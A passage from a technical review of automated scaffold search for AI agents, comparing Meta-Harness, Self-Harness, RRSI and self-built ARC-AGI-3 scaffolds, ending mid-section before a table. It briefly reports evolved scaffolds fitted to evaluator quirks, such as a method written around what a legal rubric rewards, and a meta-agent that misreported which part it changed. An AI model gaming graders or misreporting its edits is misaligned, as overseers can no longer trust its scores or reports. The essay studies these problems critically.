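A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. The loop has no rule for choosing a parent, so the meta-agent may build on any earlier scaffold or on none. Lee and colleagues deliberately kept the loop this simple so that it would improve as coding agents improve. They think this approach became practical only in early 2026.

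In a search on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult tasks in a command-line terminal, the meta-agent opened a median of 82 files per round, about 40% source code and another 40% run records. In one experiment, the team varied what the meta-agent could see. With code and scores alone, the median scaffold classified 34.6% of texts correctly. Adding written summaries of the runs barely changed this (34.9%), but the full records raised it to 50.0%. A full record of each failure is a lot of help from the evaluator, but a program can save one without anyone understanding the failure.

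People also write the meta-agent a short guide to each domain, covering the folders, the commands, the output format and the files that are off limits. Lee and colleagues recommend leaving the diagnosis of failures out of the guide, but they call its quality "the strongest lever on whether the loop works". In their experience, rewriting it helped more than adding rounds. They also suspect that after enough rounds the accumulated records influence the meta-agent more than the guide does, but they didn't test either impression. They advise running several short trial searches to debug the guide. The few hours that a search takes don't include the human work of writing and debugging it.

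### Results in three domains

| Tasks | Best human-designed rival | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | 40.9% | 48.6% |
| The same scaffold on nine new datasets | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| Olympiad-level math, average of five models | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 76.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% | 37.6% |

Text classification is the best case. The worker model sees labeled examples one at a time and must then label new texts. The winning scaffold's prompt lists every possible label, then shows the most relevant example of each, then puts very similar examples with different labels side by side. The design is sensible, and it also came first on average on datasets that weren't used in the search. But over two-thirds of its lead on the three datasets used in the search comes from one of them, predicting criminal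 charges from case descriptions, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%.

In math, the scaffold looks up solved problems in a library of over 500,000 and shows a few to the model. Lee and colleagues report a gain of 4.7 points over a model with no library, but a standard search by similarity of meaning, returning five examples, scores within 0.7 points of the evolved scaffold.

On Terminal-Bench, the team used the same 89 tasks to search for scaffolds and to score them, so the result isn't held-out. They defend this as common practice on a public leaderboard, and they checked the code for text copied from particular tasks. The search's starting scaffolds included Terminus-KIRA, a strong human-made one that scores 74.7% with Opus 4.6. The winning scaffold is mostly KIRA's code with about 80 lines added, and it scores 1.7 points higher, a gain of about one and a half tasks.

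### How the meta-agent diagnosed a failure

One ten-round search on Terminal-Bench started from Terminus-KIRA, which scored 64.4%. In round 1, the meta-agent noticed that markers the scaffold uses to detect the end of a command were leaking into the text the model reads, apparently sending the model into loops. It removed the markers and also rewrote the prompt to make the agent clean up after itself. The score fell to 58.9%. In round 2, the meta-agent kept the new prompt and changed how the agent confirms that it has finished, and the score fell again, to 57.8%.

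Before round 3, the meta-agent compared the two failed scaffolds. They had different repairs but the same new prompt, and it concluded that the prompt's cleanup instructions were making the agent delete things it still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept the repairs from round 1, and the resulting scaffold scored 63.3%. Three more changes to the agent's prompts and control logic also lowered the score. In round 7, the meta-agent wrote that all six attempts had altered something that already worked, so this time it would only add information. The new scaffold runs one command before the model's first turn and puts the results in the prompt: the files present, the programming languages and package managers installed, and the available memory. This scaffold, which saves the agent a few turns of exploring, was the best of the search.

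A good engineer would also separate two changes that were made together, but the evidence for the diagnosis was thin. The percentages match fractions of 90 attempts, so the drop in round 1 was five attempts, and round 3 ended one attempt below the start. Luck could produce differences of that size. The diagnosis may still be right, because the meta-agent could see in the run records what the agent had deleted, and it noted that telling the agent not to clean up had added 18 points in another search.

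### Self-Harness: a model revises its own scaffold

When Opus 4.6 writes a scaffold for Haiku 4.5, the weaker model benefits from the stronger one's design ability. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether a model can write its own scaffold. (Hangfan Zhang, the first author, did not lead AFlow or Hyperagents.) The experiments used MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5. Each round has three stages.

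The first stage sorts the failures. Each failed run gets three labels: what the evaluator finally rejected, how the agent's behavior contributed, and the general habit behind it. Runs with the same three labels form a group, which steers the model away from patching one task at a time. In the second stage, the same frozen model, running in its current scaffold, reads the groups and proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. The third stage is a regression test, a check that a change hasn't broken what used to work. The evaluator runs each edited scaffold on two sets of tasks, and the edit survives only if

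$$\Delta_{in} \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_{ho} \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_{in}, \Delta_{ho}) > 0$$

where $\Delta_{in}$ is the change in tasks passed on the set whose failures the model has read about, and $\Delta_{ho}$ is the change on the set it hasn't. The system merges the surviving edits and starts again.

Zhang and colleagues call the second set held-out because the model never sees its run records. But the scores on that set decide which edits survive, so it does give the search feedback, and lucky selection may inflate the gains. Pass rates on it changed as follows:

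| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

(AppWorld consists of everyday chores that span several apps.)

The Terminal-Bench figures correspond to 21 tasks with two attempts each, so MiniMax's gain of 21 points is nine extra successes in 42 attempts. The other two models each gained six successes. I would put more weight on AppWorld, where the set has 90 tasks and GLM-5's rise is far too large to be luck.

 

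GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, is one extra success in 66 attempts. No model got worse on either set, though the acceptance rule nearly guarantees that.

One of Qwen's edits addresses a failure on a Terminal-Bench task that required the agent to leave behind a script that extracts data. With the seed scaffold, the agent wrote the script, failed to overwrite it, tried several times to edit it, and finally deleted it and stopped. The evaluator found no script and failed the run. Qwen's edit adds a small piece of code that detects tool errors and inserts a warning into the model's instructions, telling it to find the missing file and create it immediately. With this edit, the agent rewrote the script, corrected its parsing, produced the output and checked it before stopping. Judging by the published code, the edit is a bit crude, because any tool error triggers the warning,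 even when no file is missing.

The seed is short, but people had already marked where improvements could go. It has separate slots for advice on starting, carrying out the work, verifying the result and recovering from errors, as well as a limit on tool calls that is switched off. One of MiniMax's three surviving edits switches that limit on and sets it to 50. The slots already contained some advice, such as to verify the result before finishing and not to repeat a failed action blindly. Qwen's later instruction that the agent must not retry exactly the same command was a more specific version of a sentence a person had written.

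### A seed with no advice

*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) removed this source of hints. Its seed has a two-sentence system prompt, the text of the task, instructions for submitting an answer, and one shell tool. It deliberately contains nothing about running tests, building the program, checking the result or keeping changes small. If a later scaffold tells the agent to run the failing test before submitting, that rule can't have come from the seed. Each edit also comes with a written record of the failed runs behind it, their supposed cause, and the tasks that should now pass, so anyone can trace a rule back to the runs that prompted it.

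The team ran the same search on real bugs in eight programming languages with three models, each of which served as both worker and meta-agent. Each search used 20 practice bugs and ran for three rounds, and the test used 50 held-out bugs per language. In C++ with Claude Haiku 4.5, the seed scaffold solved 10% of the practice bugs. Sixteen of its 18 failures occurred because the agent had edited the project's test files. When the evaluator installed its own tests, they conflicted with those edits and no test ran, so even a correct repair scored zero. The meta-agent wrote a rule against touching test files, and the practice score rose to 62.5%. In the next round it added a reminder that appears when the agent seems about to submit without running the failing test, and the score rose to 72.5%. The final scaffold solved 87.1% of the held-out bugs, compared with 12.9% for the seed.

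The human-made comparison is mini-SWE-agent, the 100-line scaffold from the first section. Averaged over the eight languages, the held-out scores come to:

| Model | Seed | mini-SWE-agent | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 56.5% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.3% | 52.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.5% | 36.1% | 34.8% |

Yang and colleagues report that the evolved scaffold matched or beat mini-SWE-agent in 14 of the 24 combinations of language and model. Their full list of scores gives 16, but two of those are in Python, where the bare seed did at least as well. The searches clearly beat a careful human design with Haiku, roughly equaled it with DeepSeek, and gained almost nothing with GPT-5-mini, which rarely made the mistakes the method can repair. The team didn't compare the search with using the same budget for extra attempts by the same model, but later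 experiments do.

### Where the rules came from

An empty seed rules out only one source of human input. The meta-agent still had its training, in which "run the tests before you submit" is surely common advice, and it had software that sorted failures for it. People wrote that software's list of failure types, which includes submissions that edit test files and so stop the evaluator's tests from running. For this type, an accompanying table recommends a rule about boundaries or verification. So before the meta-agent wrote "never modify test files", a human-written program had already identified the problem and suggested what kind of rule to add.

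An experiment by the team supports this reading. They tried different meta-agents on Go bugs, with DeepSeek as the worker. The seed scaffold scored 18.5%. The scaffold Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced from it scored 35.6%, DeepSeek's scored 33.3%, and that of GPT-OSS-20B, a much weaker model, scored 34.2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the diagnostic framework drives the gains more than the meta-agent's ability does. People built that framework, so this counts against the reply that models now do the designing. But the missing rule may also have been so easy that any model would find it, and a test with one language and one worker can't show which explanation is right.

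Much of the gain also depends on how the benchmark grades repairs. Of the 256 held-out bugs that the evolved scaffolds solved more reliably than the seed, 81% were ones where the seed's agent had edited a test file, although adding a test along with a repair is good practice in an ordinary project. AFlow's meta-agent similarly learned to put answers in a box. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and trust the comparison between scaffolds more than the absolute gains. That seems right, though the comparison also favors a scaffold that has had 20 practice bugs from which to learn how the evaluator grades.

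The team then tested whether the search can discover something that isn't general good practice. They changed the environment so that running the failing test produced an error message containing the unusual step that would fix it. The search never adopted the step. It wrote its usual advice about verification, and the held-out score fell from 76.1% to 71.7%, which is within the noise. The team interprets this as the search recalling known practices when a failure calls for them, and says it has no evidence of the search discovering new ones. The models here were small, and Meta-Harness's much stronger meta-agent identified a specific fault in Terminus-KIRA from its run records, so this limit may not hold for better models.

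### RRSI: restraining the search

A scaffold fitted to the quirks of one evaluator should do worse elsewhere. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) cites three studies in which scaffolds tuned on practice tasks carried over only partly to new ones. In September, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the problem directly in *RRSI* (Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement). (Peng Xia is not the Xia of Live-SWE-agent.) They ran Meta-Harness and three other recent systems on 120 legal tasks, all with the same seed, Claude Opus 4.8 and the same number of candidates. They then tested each system's winning scaffold on three other sets of professional tasks.

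| Scaffold | Legal tasks searched | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 89.4 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 |

Meta-Harness gained the most on the legal tasks, but little of that gain carried over elsewhere. Its winning scaffold contained a 730-word working method that opens with a notice that a strict rubric will grade the agent's file, then covers the kinds of points the legal rubric rewards. The method named no task, so a search for leaked task names would not have flagged it.

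RRSI leaves every part of the scaffold open to editing and restrains the search instead. It limits how many separate edits one candidate may combine. In round $t$ of $T$, the limit is

$$b_t = b_{min} + (b_{max} - b_{min}) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

rounded to a whole number. It starts at three or four and falls to one, so that late in the search a change in score has only one possible cause. Before the evaluator scores a candidate, a critic (another call to the same model) reads the changed code and rejects anything that contains task names, answers or other logic specific to the practice tasks. A candidate must also stay within a noise margin of the best score so far, which the team measured by testing the unchanged seed repeatedly. Any extra model use has to pay for itself in score. And the system tells the meta-agent to delete parts that have stopped producing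 gains.

The largest gain on searched tasks was 14.1 points, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With Opus 4.8 it was 6.0. On benchmarks outside the search, gains ranged from 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified to 4.7 on JobBench, a set of tasks from real professional workflows. Xia and colleagues repeated every search, which is rare in this field, and the average on the three professional benchmarks was 43.7, almost the same as the first time. When they removed all restraints, the score on the legal tasks rose to 92.8 and the average elsewhere fell to 40.3.

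The critic's contribution is harder to judge, since the team never tested the system with only the critic removed. In the coding run, the critic screened 38 candidates and rejected one outright because the meta-agent had misreported which part it changed. It caught no leaks in that run, though it may have had more to do in the others.

### Are the search rules human knowledge?

The rules are human knowledge, and Xia and colleagues say they adapted them from standard ways of preventing a statistical model from fitting noise. But the rules are about how to search, and contain nothing about law or engineering. Xia and colleagues used the same ones for coding, professional work and engineering design, changing a few numbers and including some checks specific to each domain. That is a smaller and more general contribution than an engineer makes by writing a new scaffold for every kind of task.

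The process isn't entirely automatic, though. The team set the allowance for extra model use by looking at candidates from the opening rounds and choosing values that would admit the best real improvement and reject a marginal one. The seed also supplied an important part of the result. People had already built a check into it that stops the agent just before it finishes. In the legal run, RRSI accepted four edits out of 32 candidates, and all four extend that check. The additions are useful; one, for example, reads the finished file back and reports figures from the source documents that are missing from it.

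Meta-Harness makes the opposite assumption, that a capable coding agent needs few rules. RRSI's comparison is evidence against that assumption for now, at least when the scaffold is meant to work beyond its practice tasks. A model could perhaps write the rules too, since guarding against overfitting is textbook material and the models in the Hyperagents side experiment quickly reproduced a textbook rule for choosing parents. None of these four teams tested this, because none let the meta-agent edit the rules of its own search.

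## Models that build their own scaffold for ARC-AGI-3

Lehmann and Vahdati had each model write a complete scaffold for ARC-AGI-3's games, use it to play, and then revise it. No person edited the code or gave advice during this process. Unlike most of the searches so far, theirs did not start with a scaffold that people had written or parts they had supplied for the task. They tested seven models and ran every condition three times, so the experiment also shows how much the results vary.

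### Why these games suit the question

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has several levels, which take place on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and come without instructions. The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, starts from the number of actions per level. If people needed $b$ actions for a level and the system needs $a$, finishing the level earns

$$s = \min\left\{100\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^2,\ 115\right\}$$

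A system that takes twice as many actions as people on a level gets 25 points, and one that takes more than five times as many gets none. The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Taking few actions on some levels can partly make up for taking many on others, but a system always loses points for an unfinished level, so it must finish every level to score 100.

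The 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games can test whether a model designs a good scaffold, because good scaffolds for several models already exist. On a benchmark that nobody has solved, a bad score for a self-built scaffold might only mean that the model isn't capable of the task. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 on the games in the official scaffold in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning between moves and condensing long conversations then roughly tripled the score. Scaffolds that people developed for these games have since brought the same model to 100.

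### Starting from an almost empty repository

The model does its building in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent that stays the same throughout. The procedure is as follows:

1. The model gets a repository with documentation of the games' interface and rules, a small program for calling the model during play, and a price list. It has to write a program that plays a game from start to finish by itself.
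2. A check runs the new scaffold briefly on two practice games. The scaffold must start, act and exit properly, but needs no particular score. If it fails, the model gets the error logs and can repair it, up to ten times.
3. The scaffold plays five practice games. The model then receives the scaffold's code, the full records of play, the scores and the costs. It may change anything or leave the scaffold as it is.
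4. The revised scaffold goes through the same check and the same five games, and the model revises it a second time.

The same model builds the scaffold and plays through it. Each run yields a lineage of three versions, the original and two revisions. Lehmann and Vahdati tested seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, which made nine conditions. With three lineages per condition, there were 27 lineages and 81 versions. The evaluator ran all 81 on the five practice games and twenty held-out games, at a total cost of at least $18,000.

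The starting prompt doesn't mention any technique. Its instructions are to aim mainly for a high score, use model calls sparingly, and make more calls only where they should improve the score meaningfully.

### Scores from zero to 97

All 27 lineages produced a working scaffold. The table gives average scores on the held-out games.

| Model and reasoning effort | First version | Second revision | Range of final scores |
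|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 82.9 | 94.4 | 92.6–97.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 42.0 | 41.9 | 22.0–54.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 31.3 | 40.0 | 36.4–46.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 26.2 | 28.6 | 12.7–53.6 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 21.1 | 23.8 | 13.8–31.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 11.7 | 15.4 | 2.5–26.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.5–1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.3–1.9 |
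| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1–0.8 |

(The first GPT-6 Astra figure follows from the overall average.)

GPT-6 Astra did far better than all the other conditions, which average 42 or less. One of its scaffolds scored 97.1 before any revision. This is the clearest case yet of a model building a near-perfect scaffold for a difficult interactive task without a starting design.

The models built quite different scaffolds. Astra's keep a Python process running for each game and reuse strategies that have worked. Sol's show the model the grid as an image and prompt it to plan several moves at once. Opus 5 wrote programs that simulate the game and search for a plan, calling the model only 14 to 18 times per game. The median final scaffold has about 2,900 lines of Python, including tests.

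A model could score low because it designed a bad scaffold or because it played badly. To separate the two, Lehmann and Vahdati ran some finished scaffolds with a different model as the player. In scaffolds built by Sol, Terra and Luna scored 19 to 26 points less than Sol did, and only 1 to 6 points more than in their own, so weak play holds them back. Weak design holds Sonnet back, because replacing it with Sol as the player in Sonnet's scaffolds added only 1 or 2 points, while Sol scored about 25 points more in its own scaffolds.

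These swaps also suggest that Sol's scaffolds don't contain most of the skill needed for the games. If they did, a weaker player should do well in them, as any model would in a scaffold that replays human moves, but Terra and Luna barely benefited. Each combination ran only once per lineage, though the differences are large.

### What two revisions achieved

Two rounds of revision raised the average score by 8.42 points on the practice games and by 2.80 on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the data fit anything from a slight loss to a useful improvement. Fifteen lineages gained and twelve lost, or nine and three if changes of less than five points count as ties. The experiment could reliably detect only an average change of at least about 6.5 points, so it would probably have missed a real gain of three points.

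The gap between practice and held-out gains is better established, at 5.62 points with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77. Before the revisions, the scaffolds scored about the same on both sets (26.1 and 24.5). In many of the earlier searches, part of such a gap comes from testing many candidates and picking a top scorer that was partly lucky. This experiment had no such selection, so the revisions probably suit the five practice games better than games in general. The gap shrinks to 3.0 points when one of the practice games is left out.

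Astra gained 11.4 points on average and Opus 5 at extra-high effort gained 8.7. Without Astra, the average gain falls to 1.7. Terra got worse in all three lineages. Stronger models may be better at revising, but the evidence is weak because each condition had only three lineages and Sol at extra-high effort gained nothing. Models that play poorly also produce less useful feedback, and five of the six records that Sonnet revised from contained no completed levels.

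In all 54 revisions, the models inspected the records of individual games, made a change that addressed a problem in those records, and produced a scaffold that passed the check. Even so, held-out results improved after some revisions and worsened after others. This suggests that diagnosing a failure in one game is easier than predicting how the fix will affect twenty others.

No model chose to keep its existing version. Every revision changed at least 84 lines, and the median was 449. Lehmann and Vahdati later tried using the version from each lineage that scored highest on the practice games. This rule picks the original in nine lineages and raises the average held-out gain from 2.80 to 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68). It also cuts the number of lineages with a held-out loss from twelve to five. They chose the rule after seeing the held-out scores, so it still needs a new test.

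They conclude that producing a revision and deciding whether to use it are separate abilities, and that their models showed only the first. That is a little harsh, because the rule of keeping the highest-scoring version relies on scores the models didn't have. A model had to hand over each revision before it had played its five practice games, and the coding sessions had no live game for trying changes. An engineer in the same position would also have had to guess. The result does show the value of this rule, which people built into most of the earlier searches. The rule contains no knowledge of the games, yet following it scored 1.7 points higher than always using the latest version, more than half the gain from the two revisions themselves.

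### One lineage that rose and one that fell

One of Sol's lineages at high effort scored 20.38 at first and 29.24 after its first revision. The records then showed that three of the five practice games had hit the scaffold's own limit of 100 decisions. The model raised the limit to 120. It also gave the player information about animations and object shapes, and a memory of completed levels. The score rose to 53.56, and the cost stayed at about $8 per game.

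Some of that was luck. Lehmann and Vahdati ran the final scaffold nine more times, and the ten runs averaged 48.5, with scores from 43.4 to 55.4. All ten are far above the starting score, so the improvement is real. Since several changes came at once, nobody knows which helped.

By contrast, the score of a Sol lineage at extra-high effort fell from 43.95 to 21.99. Its original scaffold carried the model's conversation forward from move to move and condensed it when it grew too long. The first revision replaced this with independent calls, each given a short notebook and the latest result. Over both revisions, the cost fell from $31.39 to $7.18 per game. Lehmann and Vahdati did not rerun this lineage, but the 22-point loss is much larger than the variation they measured elsewhere.

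They leave open whether the lost context caused the fall. It seems the likely cause, since the revision removed much the same thing that had tripled Sol's score in OpenAI's test. But the model was also following an instruction in its prompt to use model calls economically, and it cut the cost by 77%. The practice score fell as well, from 37.1 to 31.7 over the two revisions, although the second recovered part of the first one's loss. Across the experiment, 18 of the 27 lineages became cheaper, and nine of those also lost points on the held-out games. The human instruction to save money may therefore have held back the scores.

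### The distance to Tycho

Lehmann and Vahdati knew what a good scaffold for these games looks like because they had helped to build one. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes a scaffold in which a model can write a Python program that simulates the game it is playing. The program tracks hidden facts, predicts what each action will do, draws the resulting grid and detects when a level is won or lost. The model can test the program against everything seen so far, then use it to try plans without using real actions.

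The main design question was when to build such a program. The team compared four arrangements on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 4.8. The best arrangement scored 88.49 and let the player decide when to ask a second agent to build or repair the simulation. Repairing it automatically after every wrong prediction made the simulations much more accurate but lowered the score to 83.07. An accurate simulation doesn't reveal the goal of the game, and the next move often doesn't depend on the simulation. With the best arrangement, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both scored 100. Opus 5 finished all 183 levels in 61% fewer actions than the human baselines.

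At the same reasoning effort, Opus 5's self-built scaffolds average 39.95 on twenty of those games. The 60-point difference looks like a measure of what human designers contribute, but Lehmann and Vahdati warn against reading it that way, for several reasons:

- The Tycho team chose among its four arrangements by their scores on all 25 public games. The twenty held-out games had no influence on the self-built scaffolds.
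- Tycho keeps a complete record of play that the model can consult at any time. Most of the self-built scaffolds keep much less.
- Tycho makes roughly 600 model calls per game with Opus 5, and the self-built scaffolds make 18. Spending doesn't explain everything, though. Retrodict, another human-steered scaffold, scored 99.86 with Sol for about $26 per game, less than two of Sol's own first versions cost to score about 44.
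- A stronger model closes most of the gap by itself, as Astra's scores show.

The people behind Tycho also had more chances to learn than the models did. They ran experiments and changed the design between runs based on the results, while each model had two revisions and was asked to save money. Human steering here means that people decided which changes to try and keep, not that they wrote the code.

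A comparison with general-purpose tools is a bigger problem for the reply that models can now design their own scaffolds. Lehmann and Vahdati cite a test in which Sol scored 61.1 on these games in Codex, OpenAI's ordinary coding agent, with no scaffold made for the games. Its self-built scaffolds average 41.9 at best. The reasoning settings and spending may differ, but Sol apparently scored higher in a standard coding agent than in any scaffold it designed for the games.

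### What people supplied

This setup is among the leanest covered so far. Lehmann and Vahdati supplied no seed design, no list of techniques, no ready-made parts and no rules for any game. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* used a human-written program to sort the failures and suggest what kind of rule to add. Lehmann and Vahdati instead gave the model the raw records, 352 megabytes over the 54 revisions, and left it to find the problems itself.

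People did supply the following:

- OpenCode, with its tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. It is a substantial human-made scaffold, although the models used it only to build and not to play.
- The documentation, which explains the interface and the scoring. A player without it would have to discover that wasted actions cost points.
- The check on two practice games, with logs of each failure. Of the 81 versions, 35 needed repairs before they passed it.
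- The five practice games and the form of the feedback: code, records of play, scores, actions and costs.
- The goal of balancing score against cost, and the limit of two revisions.

None of this helps much with solving a game. The check helps most, because it gets a broken scaffold running, but it gives no hint about how to play well. Astra's results therefore count strongly against the view that people merely moved their know-how from the scaffold into the setup. Only tests on unpublished games could settle whether training data contributed to the results, because the games used are public and Lehmann and Vahdati acknowledge that some models may have been trained on them.

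### Scaffolds for other kinds of work

In *HarnessDev*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a similar question by testing six models in four other fields. Each model starts from a minimal seed and a few example cases and builds a complete scaffold. In a second stage, it revises the scaffold using feedback from its runs. The tests comprise 2,207 tasks, and the models don't see the evaluation tasks while they build.

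In programming and in search and research, the models' scaffolds remained well behind mature human-made ones. In writing and in machine-learning experiments, they matched or beat the human-made scaffolds chosen for comparison. One possible reason is that engineers have spent years refining coding agents and far less time on scaffolds for writing, so the human-made writing scaffolds were easier to match. If so, the results reflect where people have put their effort as much as what models can design.

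The results of the revision stage were similar to those on ARC-AGI-3. Some scaffolds improved, but the gains were unstable and carried over only partly to held-out tasks. The gains also depended strongly on which model ran the finished scaffold, as they had in Meta Agent Search two years earlier.

### Revising the scaffold during play

In all these experiments, the scaffold stays fixed while the model plays. Some scaffolds now let a model improve during a game, as a person does. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one in which the model can rewrite four things as it plays: its own instructions, a memory of facts and guesses, a set of skills (short Python routines that carry out moves), and helper agents for particular jobs. A separate model call, the Refiner, periodically rereads the record of play and corrects all four. It also runs whenever the player finishes a level or loses.

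With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Continual Harness scored 20.5 on the public games for $774. Hermes, a general agent that can also save skills and memories, scored 8.3 with the same model for $5,674. Hermes finished more levels (70 to 64), but on those levels it used 15.3 times as many actions as people did, compared with 1.5 times for Continual Harness. Saved skills produced 62% of Continual Harness's moves. Hermes wrote similar routines, such as pathfinding programs, but almost never saved them, so it kept writing them again.

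Karten credits the gain to reusable skills and to the Refiner, based on the records of play. But the two agents also differ in many other ways, including when they stop. Lehmann and Vahdati cite another experiment, covered in the next section, in which adapting the scaffold within each game also helped on this benchmark.

People decided that the scaffold should have skills and a memory, and when the Refiner should run. For ARC-AGI-3 they also made three changes by hand, one of which attaches a confidence rating from 1 to 5 to every memory so that guesses aren't mistaken for facts. These are general ideas about how to learn, but the model supplies the knowledge of each game, which an engineer might otherwise write into a scaffold.

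In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and Thomas built the same four editable parts into a general coding agent for the company Prime Intellect. The model works inside a persistent Python session, where it can search its own history and start copies of itself with ordinary function calls. With Opus 5, Prime Agent scores 95.5 on ARC-AGI-3. The jump from 20.5 reflects a much stronger model as well as a different scaffold, so it is weak evidence of how much the self-revision contributes. The score does show that a general-purpose scaffold can come close to the specialized ones.

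### How strong models do in simple scaffolds

NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its agent system AVO had raised Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from a baseline of 30% to 100%, and presented this as proof of what system design can do. The company was crediting its engineers, as do critics who say that people supplied the intelligence. That credit is fair for the models of last summer. The table compares the self-built scaffolds with simpler and more elaborate ones.

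| Scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 13.3 | 30 | 62.7 |
| Minimal, with the model's reasoning kept | 38.3 | – | 99.9 |
| Built by the model itself | 41.9 | 40.0 | 94.4 |
| Tycho | 100 | 100 | – |

(The self-built scores are for the twenty held-out public games, at the highest effort tested. Sol's other scores are for all 25 public games. Astra's first two scores are for games that ARC Prize has not published, and the Opus 5 baseline is NVIDIA's figure.)

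The rows mix different games and settings, so small differences between them aren't meaningful. Still, the scaffolds Sol built do about as well as a minimal scaffold that keeps the model's reasoning, and the ones Astra built do no better than that minimal scaffold. The models can build working scaffolds, but there is no sign that their scaffolds beat a general-purpose memory on these games.

*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested the parts of that memory separately, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. ARC Prize's Standard harness drops the oldest turns when the conversation gets too long. Its Provider Adapter harness summarizes them and also sends the model its own earlier reasoning, and it scored 63 points higher. Summarizing old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of that gap when the prompt included a sentence inviting the model to repeat anything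 it wanted to remember, and only 43% without that sentence. These percentages are rough because they come from single runs. If they are about right, one sentence of human advice added about 27 points, but the advice would suit any long task and contains nothing about games.

Specialized scaffolds designed by people still lead where models are weaker. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where teams report their own scores on the public games, the entries scoring 99 or higher are human-designed scaffolds such as Tycho, Retrodict and baseline1. Continual Harness has 20.5, and an entry that evolved its team of agents automatically has 12.3, but both date from the spring and early summer and used older models. ARC Prize also runs a competition in which open models have to play offline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%.

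A specialized scaffold can now add little to the strongest model's score. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the Provider Adapter, which supplies no strategy for the games. Gregory Kamradt predicted that smarter models would need less of a harness, and this has held up well on his own benchmark, at least for scaffolds that contain knowledge of the task. The strongest model can write a good scaffold for these games but no longer needs one, which weakens the objection for a different reason than its opponents gave.

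## Searched scaffolds against repeated attempts by the same model

A search for a better scaffold runs the same model many times on the same tasks and keeps the candidates that score well. This alone can raise the score, even if no candidate is better designed than the starting scaffold, because some attempts succeed by luck and the search keeps them. A search can also fit a scaffold to its practice tasks, so that it helps only on those tasks.

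Ruling out both explanations requires a matched budget and held-out tasks. A matched budget gives a simpler rival method the same amount of model use and feedback. Few of the searches described so far had both controls. *HarnessFlow* (2026), a newer search method, hides its test tasks from the search and gives Meta-Harness the same budget of 15 candidates. But comparing two searches doesn't show whether either one beats repeated attempts by the same model.

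### Pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers measure the effect of extra attempts by comparing pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, with pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a model tries to fix each of four calendar bugs ten times. It fixes the first bug every time, the second five times, the third once and the fourth never. That makes 16 successes in 40 attempts, so pass@1 is 40%. It fixed three of the four bugs at least once, so pass@10 is 75%. With a new scaffold, the model fixes the first bug ten times, the second nine times and the other two never. Pass@1 rises to 47.5% because the model fixes the second bug more often, but pass@10 falls to 50% because it no longer fixes the third.

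When k is smaller than the number of attempts, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{f_1+f_2+\dots+f_N}{N}, \qquad f_i = \binom{n-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $n$ is the number of attempts at each, and $c_i$ is the number of successes on task $i$. For each task, $f_i$ is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ are all failures. For the original scaffold in the example, pass@5 comes to 62%. So if tests can pick out a working repair, five tries lift the result from 40% to 62% with no change to the scaffold. A search that tries five scaffolds on these bugs has to beat 62%, not 40%.

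### Terminal-Bench with five attempts each

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks that Meta-Harness used. (Yike Wang, the first author, did not lead the Huxley-Gödel Machine.) Every method started from the same minimal scaffold, with a single tool for running commands, and had five attempts per task:

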